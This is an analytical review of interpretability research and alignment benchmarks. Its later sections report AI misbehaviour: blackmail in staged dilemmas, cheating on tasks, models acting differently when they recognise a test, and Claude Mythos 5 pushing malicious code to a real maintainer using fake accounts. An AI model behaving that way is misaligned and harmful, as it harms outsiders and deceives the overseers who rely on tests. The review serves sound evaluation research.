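Interpretability researchers want to explain the networks themselves. Nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand; training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and its developers can't read those numbers as a program. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes their hope that this would explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps even anticipate problems in models not yet built. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that looking inside models might let developers block all "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to break its rules, instead of discovering them one by one.

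Interpretability's founding questions are how a trained network computes its outputs and whether people can use that knowledge to tell if the network is safe.

### Probes, circuits and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* predicts one fact from the activations, such as whether a user is asking for something harmful. McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero. A *circuit* is a small set of a network's parts and connections that together do a particular job.

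Single neurons are often hard to interpret. One famous neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that when a network has more concepts than neurons, unrelated concepts share neurons.

Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts again. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines it, a sparse autoencoder turns the activations *x* into a list *z*, usually much longer, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

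- *z* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)
- rebuilt *x* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Training sets the numbers in *W* and *b*. It penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many entries of *z* at once, so most entries are zero for any given text. Each entry is called a *feature*, and researchers hope it will match a concept. For a recipe, the active features might include one for baking and one for lists of instructions. Researchers can also *steer* a model by increasing a feature's activity, then check whether the model starts talking about cake, for example.

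### Explanations of untrained networks

Early interpretability research relied heavily on striking examples. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata looks back at a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which introduced many researchers to superposition. In it, a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata writes that this was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw. He now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network recovers the car from the dog neurons.

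Pictures could be just as persuasive. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. (One of the researchers was Moritz Hardt, who later defended benchmarks.)

The simplest kind of map uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a network computes 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, the gradient is (3, −2), so different weights give a different map. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backward. The gradient maps changed, but maps from a popular variant called guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when the network could no longer recognise anything.

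They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. If a map of a medical scan looks the same whether the network learned from real diagnoses or random ones, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Judging the maps by eye was misleading. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so a black background stays blank and a map of a handwritten digit looks like the digit whatever the network is doing. With these methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised much of the network, although the positive and negative values in the map no longer matched the originals. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no information about the network, produced images very similar to some saliency maps.

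The controls have limits too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the pictures used. Guided backpropagation passed the test when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. In a photograph with one bird in the middle, a method has little else to highlight, so even a useless map may look right.

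Evaluations of sparse autoencoders have had the same problem. Researchers often score an autoencoder's features automatically. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature, and the score depends on how well a model can use that description to predict where else the feature will be active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that such scores did not distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights.

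Even a random network responds differently to different words, so a sparse autoencoder may find a feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday". The feature is easy to describe, but the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. A high score therefore shows that people can describe when a feature is active, but not that the feature explains something the network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "active" spots in the salmon's brain because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Testing 50,000 spots, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, would produce about 50 false alarms on average. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to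 treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against rival explanations.

### Rebuilding activations became the goal

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder against, so researchers competed to rebuild activations more accurately while using fewer features at a time. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that its team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. New designs improved the scores, but the team did not know what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be for the features to be useful.

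One common score made the errors look minor. It uses the model's *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, erasing a layer's activations raises it to 12.0, and replacing them with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it only to 2.5. The autoencoder has then "recovered" 95 percent of the difference. But Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

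Accurate rebuilding also doesn't guarantee the right features. We can describe any point on a map by how far north and east it is, or by how far northeast and northwest. Both descriptions are perfectly accurate, so we can't use accuracy to determine which directions the mapmaker used. The preference for few active features is supposed to identify the right ones, but when two concepts usually occur together, merging them into one feature can reduce the number of active features.

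Researchers can measure the problem with artificial data whose true features they choose. In 2026 *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that three of four leading designs explained about 71 percent of the variation in such data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found that one design reconstructed the data better by exploiting noise, without learning the true features. They regard artificial data as a minimum test because it is built to satisfy the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work in a real language model.

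### What SAEBench, AxBench and MIB score

Three benchmarks released in 2025 set harder tests for interpretability methods. *SAEBench* (2025) mainly compares sparse autoencoders with one another on a range of tests. In one, a simple classifier may use only a few features to identify the language of a text or a person's profession. If the classifier can recognise French from a single feature, the autoencoder has captured that concept in one feature, whereas another autoencoder might spread it over fifty. A different test looks for *absorption*, in which, for example, a feature for words starting with S stops responding to "short" because a feature for that word responds instead.

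Designs that did better on the usual scores did not reliably do better on SAEBench's more practical tests. A high score on the classification test would show that a few features capture concepts the testers had already thought of, but not that the network uses those features or that the autoencoder has found other concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also consider the benchmarks based on real language models too noisy to show which designs are better.

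*AxBench* (2025) scores how well different methods steer a language model toward a concept. For example, the model might have to answer a cooking question while mentioning bridges. Another language model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the total zero, so a method gets no points if it makes the model talk about bridges but ignore the cooking question.

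The most important baseline was asking the model to mention the concept, and it beat every other method. Giving the model extra training came second, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at detecting concepts in text. It worked better to average the activations for texts with the concept, subtract the average for texts without it, and use the difference as a detector.

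A high steering score shows that a method can control what a model writes, which is useful, but the winning prompt reveals nothing about how the model works inside. The low score for sparse autoencoders is also less decisive than it seemed. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label the features, which brought sparse autoencoders close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a low-compute form of extra training. So AxBench had partly measured how people chose the features. But sparse autoencoders were attractive because they might find concepts without anyone labelling examples first, and using supervision gives up some of that advantage.

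*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) comes closest to scoring an explanation of how a model works. The benchmark covers four tasks and five models. In one of its two parts, competitors identify a circuit, the components and connections in a model that matter most for a task. A good circuit preserves the model's behaviour while using as little of the model as possible.

In the other, competitors say where a model stores an intermediate result. Suppose a researcher thinks certain activations record whether to carry a one when the model adds 47 and 25. The researcher replaces them with activations from 41 + 23, where there is nothing to carry. If the researcher is right, the model should now answer 62 instead of 72.

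The best method for finding intermediate results learned from labelled examples which directions in the activations to change. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. A high score in this part is evidence about cause and effect, because the researcher predicts what will happen when a particular piece of the model changes. But the researcher has to propose the intermediate result first, and the evidence covers only the tasks tested.

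Competition may weaken even this evidence. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a two-part contest held on MIB. In one part, entrants improved their circuits by combining several methods and by dropping components whose effects were unstable. In the other, they gained a lot by using more flexible, non-linear methods to translate activations into concepts. A sufficiently flexible translator can do some of the computation itself, so it may partly compute the "carry" it appears to find in the model. A simple test would be to run the same translator on an untrained model, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps.

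### Does an explanation have to be useful?

Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, argued in 2023 that interpretability researchers should show that their tools help with tasks engineers care about, such as finding flaws, and do so better than simpler tools. Otherwise researchers can keep producing attractive explanations without discovering that they are wrong.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this kind. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, and then tested the probes on different jailbreaks. An ordinary probe can use all the activations, so it might learn coincidental patterns in the training data. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features to rely on the concept of harm itself and so work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

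The opposite happened. With 4,046 training examples, ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Probes using a single feature did much worse, and those using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also got worse when it used the rebuilt activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had thrown away relevant information.

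The features did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could spot similar faults. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, which makes their conclusion more credible.

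Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disagreed about what the probing experiments show. He argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce probes that handle new cases better, because a good list of a model's concepts need not make a good classifier. He considers an ordinary probe a rival to interpretability when people use it only to classify requests, because they never examine what it has learned.

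A participant in the same discussion suggested another way a correct explanation could lose. The model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the testers' labels. A probe trained on the labels will match them better, while a feature that captures the model's concept might better predict when the model will refuse a request. Predicting refusals would be a fairer test because it would check the explanation against the model's behavior.

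Marks is right that one lost contest cannot show that a feature is false. But Smith and colleagues were also pessimistic because other people had found similar results for steering and for removing knowledge, and because most clear successes came from narrow or contrived problems. They thought that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where the method wins.

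An explanation can also be useful when no benchmark scores it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, gives the example of Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new way of visualising networks to improve a network's design. The result was a leading classifier on ImageNet, a contest that had nothing to do with interpretability.

### Finding a planted flaw

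In an *auditing game*, people try to discover something hidden in a model. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known faults in the system that grades chatbots' answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

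Auditing games address both sides of the argument about scoring. Each game has a known answer, so a team can't win with a story that is only plausible, but the team isn't told which concept to look for, as it would be with a labelled dataset. Google DeepMind's team considers these games a test of whether people can understand what is going on inside a model.

Still, a team can find the goal without explaining how the model pursues it. Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a strong baseline in his own game. A team that finds the documents used to instill the goal has identified it without looking inside the model.

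A newer method passed a version of the test without that shortcut. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. AI agents using this tool beat the baselines on an automated auditing benchmark and could succeed even without the flawed model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

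The training rewards the two models only for accurate rebuilding, so they could in principle settle on descriptions that are useful to each other but misleading to people. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They also checked their main findings by other methods, which is important because a fluent sentence is even easier to believe than a picture of a bird.

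Auditing games also need controls, in the form of models without a planted flaw. If every model has one, a team that always reports a flaw will look good. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arises by itself, because researchers created it with a particular set of training examples. Success in the game is evidence that a method can find that sort of flaw, but weaker evidence that a model is safe when the method finds nothing.

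### Two laboratories change course

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they were giving less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. By the end of the year, their team had also dropped the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now picks a step toward making advanced AI safe, finds a task on today's models that can stand in for that step, and tries the simplest methods first.

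Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored zero percent for misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised the tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in the activations that represented this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. Google DeepMind's team concludes that partial understanding can be enough, but admits that it is hard to be sure such a change removes only the recognition of tests and has no side effects.

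The team knows that its substitute tasks are subject to Goodhart's law. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and miss every carefully planned deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, calls this the approach's main risk. The team responds by continually looking for ways a model could do well on a task without achieving the real goal, and by replacing the task when that happens.

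Some researchers object that important discoveries often come from curiosity. Newton could not have predicted the uses of a theory of motion, and might have abandoned it if he had needed results within a few years. Google DeepMind's team concedes that complete reverse engineering might still work with more time, but considers it one bet among several.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly pursued a full account of how networks work, and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a full account had proved difficult, while the need for partial answers had become urgent. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why. Newer models also do more of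 their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from what the models write. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn internal activity into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Displacement or a change of question?

Interpretability researchers were asking how networks compute long before SAEBench, AxBench and MIB existed, so we can check whether the winning methods help answer that question. Prompting won at steering but doesn't explain how a network computes. The best methods on MIB are relevant to the question, at least for small tasks. The methods' results have not generalized well. Better reconstruction did not produce better features, and sparse autoencoders' relative performance on AxBench changed when people chose the features differently.

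The 2024 competition to reconstruct activations with sparse autoencoders comes closest to a contest replacing the scientific question. Researchers improved a score for months without learning much about whether the features were real. But the benchmarks that followed helped end that competition by comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods.

The changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic look more like a deliberate choice, since both teams announced that they were giving up complete explanation as their main aim and gave their reasons. They still ask the second half of the founding question, whether looking inside a model can show if it is safe, but they no longer wait for a full answer to the first half. This could still leave too few researchers working on the first half. Explaining only the behaviour that causes trouble today may also give little warning of problems in later models,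 and such warning was one of the original hopes.

However, work on the first half continues elsewhere. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers were working on reverse engineering, compared with 30 to 60 on the pragmatic approach. Anthropic has not dropped sparse autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new work on them in June.

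Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers gave up on neurons too early. In a preliminary check of a language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates about 90 percent of neuron directions had one main function, 7 percent had two related functions, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. This could help explain why sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons on MIB. His estimate also contrasts with a 2023 project of his at OpenAI, which could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model by its most generous measure.

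Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on what counts as one job, and advises against trying to optimise them. The procedure also needs the control that the saliency maps failed, which is to run it on an untrained model. If it found a main job for most neurons there too, the 90 percent figure would be weak evidence about what the trained model had learned.

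## Are alignment benchmarks measuring safety?

Most alignment benchmarks score a model's behavior, while interpretability researchers look for evidence of safety inside the model. Alignment research began with the question of whether a system will act as people intend in situations nobody tested. A benchmark can contain only situations somebody thought of, so a good score answers that question only if good behavior in the test carries over to other situations.

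### Truth, refusals and staged dilemmas

Some benchmarks test whether a model states the truth. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common mistakes, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis (Ren, Basart et al., *Safetywashing*, 2024). In its multiple-choice version, the score is the share of questions for which the model picks the true answer.

Refusal tests count how often a model declines harmful requests. Testers usually count how often it declines harmless ones too, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A model can do well on one count and badly on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports how the model behaved as an *agent*, carrying out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with security tasks that were harmless or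 had legitimate uses, but it refused malicious requests least often.

Staged dilemmas put an agent in a situation where it could reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one used in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), the model is working through a company's email when it learns that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The score is the share of runs in which the model tries to blackmail him. This kind of test comes closer to the founding question than a quiz does, because the model has to act, but it covers very few situations.

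### Safer or just more capable?

In 2024 Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything that ordinary benchmarks did not. For their main results they compared 26 chat models in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.
2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. This sum became the model's capability score. It captured about 71 percent of the variation, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest.
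3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings have a correlation of 100 percent, and exactly opposite ones have a correlation of −100 percent.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
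| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people like in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Deciding alike for people of different groups | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |

The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation with one another of about 68 percent, and TruthfulQA and ETHICS correlated at least that strongly with general ability. A company that trains a larger model on more text will therefore probably raise its scores on both without doing any safety research, and can advertise the increase as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

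The choice of formula can decide whether a score measures safety or ability. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always says it is 90 percent sure, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always says it is 60 percent sure. Both judge their own reliability perfectly. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better:

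- First model: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09
- Second model: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

A model can get a much better Brier score just because it knows more. In Ren and colleagues' data on language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. A formula that directly compares stated confidence with the share of right answers had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer to consult, even if only because it knows more. But developers would make that improvement anyway, because customers want accurate answers. A low correlation is weak evidence that a benchmark measures safety, since a test scored by tossing a coin would have one too.

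The negative correlations are more worrying. More capable models tended to recognise moral considerations better but also to flatter users more, so recognising what is right did not ensure that they did it. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of behaviour do, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

The study used the models of its day, some of them very small, so its exact percentages may not hold for current ones. Later work has focused on how models behave, and has found that greater ability can also improve a safety score in another way, because a more capable model may be better at recognising when it is being tested.

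### When the model suspects a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and in 1 percent when it does. If it recognises 20 percent of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1, or 8.2 percent.

Its successor also misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases where it doesn't suspect a test and 1 percent of those where it does, but it suspects a test in 80 percent of cases. The measured rate is now 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8 percent. The score has improved by about two-thirds, although the model behaves no better in either situation. If ordinary users rarely give it reason to suspect a test, it will still misbehave in nearly 10 percent of similar cases.

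A small experiment suggests that recent models can cheat less when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs the prompt began with an extra line, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs. It hardly affected the slightly older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it.

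The experiment took only a couple of days, and the author calls it tentative. The extra line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the author's other staged tasks, but it did exploit weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming task.

Anthropic looks in its models' internal activity for signs that they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this recognition shaped a definite choice in 43 percent of the company's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

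To correct the score, a tester needs to know both how often the model suspected a test and how often it misbehaved when it did. In the invented example, the tester could not work back from 2.8 percent to 10 knowing only that the model suspected a test in 80 percent of cases. Even comparing runs in which the model was suspicious with runs in which it wasn't could mislead, because a model may become suspicious mainly in the crudest scenarios, where it might have behaved differently anyway.

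A better experiment changes the suspicion and leaves the scenario alone, as Lindsey's team did when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests.

### Fake accounts and a real developer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

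In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the person were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether an honest mistake could explain this. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, so they edited that summary and let the model continue with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

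After about four additions, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 separately, it usually said correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. A test that only asked the model about right and wrong would have missed this behavior, because the model usually answered such questions correctly.

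AISI then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how widespread the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
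| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's reasoning suggests it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did attack. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of skill, and making such a model more capable could also make it more dangerous.

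The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also wrote much more often that the exercise might be an alignment test, which Mythos 5 had considered in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or recognition of the test explains the drop.

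Test recognition is probably not the whole explanation. Suppose Opus 5 had Mythos 5's 60 percent attack rate whenever it suspected nothing, and never attacked when it suspected a test. It would have had to suspect a test in about 98 percent of runs to bring its measured rate down to 1 percent. Such near-perfect detection is possible, especially since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, but a mixture of better conduct and more suspicion fits the figures more easily.

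A model can also look worse than it is when it treats a test as fake. GPT-6 Astra's output correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs. A model may attack more readily when it treats everyone involved as fictional than it would on the open internet. So GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent could be too high, while the newer Claude models' rates could be too low.

### Training on cases like the test

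The most direct evidence that an alignment score can stop tracking alignment comes from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop models from misbehaving in three staged dilemmas, which offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They mostly used older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose basic training had ended before the test became public, so that training could not have included descriptions of the test.

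Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of runs on average. The researchers first gave it about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, then tried examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values. Finally, they used a quite different set in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
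|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining them with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people on difficult decisions | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two kinds of training produced equally good test scores, though with different amounts of data. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit that was not based on these dilemmas. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit. The model trained to give advice did best in the audit's overall misbehaviour category.

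The quality of the reasons seems to have mattered a lot. A Claude model made the advice examples by drafting answers and then rewriting them to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training by trial and error.

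Training on cases like the test was inefficient. Worse, as Kutasov and colleagues point out, it removes the warning sign without removing much of the problem. Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than later models did. It had also learned to recognise tests. Both are reasons not to take its near-zero rate as evidence of general good conduct.

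This was an example of Goodhart's law, and the researchers caught it because they had kept a separate test. They stopped training new models on the staged cases and turned to methods that might work more widely. The success of these methods is still limited to what Anthropic's own audits cover, and the researchers do not fully understand why they work better. Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

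### A limit based on predicting text

Another proposal is to use a benchmark to decide when developers should slow down. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for this purpose. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own perplexity figures and argued that such figures could inform safety standards shared by all developers.

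Developers calculate perplexity after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If the model gives the right token probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

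Under one proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for common limits. Perplexity would show roughly how capable a model is, and so how good the safeguards need to be, but not whether the model is safe.

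Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit.

The first is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on a combined capability measure that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

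Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph, although the later model was far more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast open-weight models would improve if their perplexity stayed the same. At fixed perplexity, scores on Epoch's capability index rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which is uncertain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

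Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its perplexity look worse with almost no downside. Under a limit, it would gain by making its system look weaker than it is, whereas people in a contest try to make theirs look better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing Z is infinite.

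A subtler trick would be to make a model very bad at predicting one common token. Suppose the model's average loss is 2 and the token makes up a fiftieth of the text. If the loss on that token rises from 2 to 22, the average rises to 2.4 and perplexity goes from about 7.4 to 11, but the model could be almost as useful as before. An auditor could read the training code or briefly retrain the model to see whether the lost ability returns. Larsen and colleagues admit it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have good reasons for an unusual training method.

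The third drawback is that the limit, though meant to improve safety, would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains models in thousands of environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses later training, and that results are hard to compare between companies. Kaplan wants developers to also track a model's overall ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think an imperfect limit would gain time and people could improve it. That seems a sensible reason to use perplexity as one measure among several, but not to rely on it alone.

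### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

In the older contests, only people could adapt to the test. Deep Blue's builders added features after studying its games against Kasparov, and researchers tuned their networks to ImageNet. Today's models can also behave differently when they detect a test, even if nobody intended them to.

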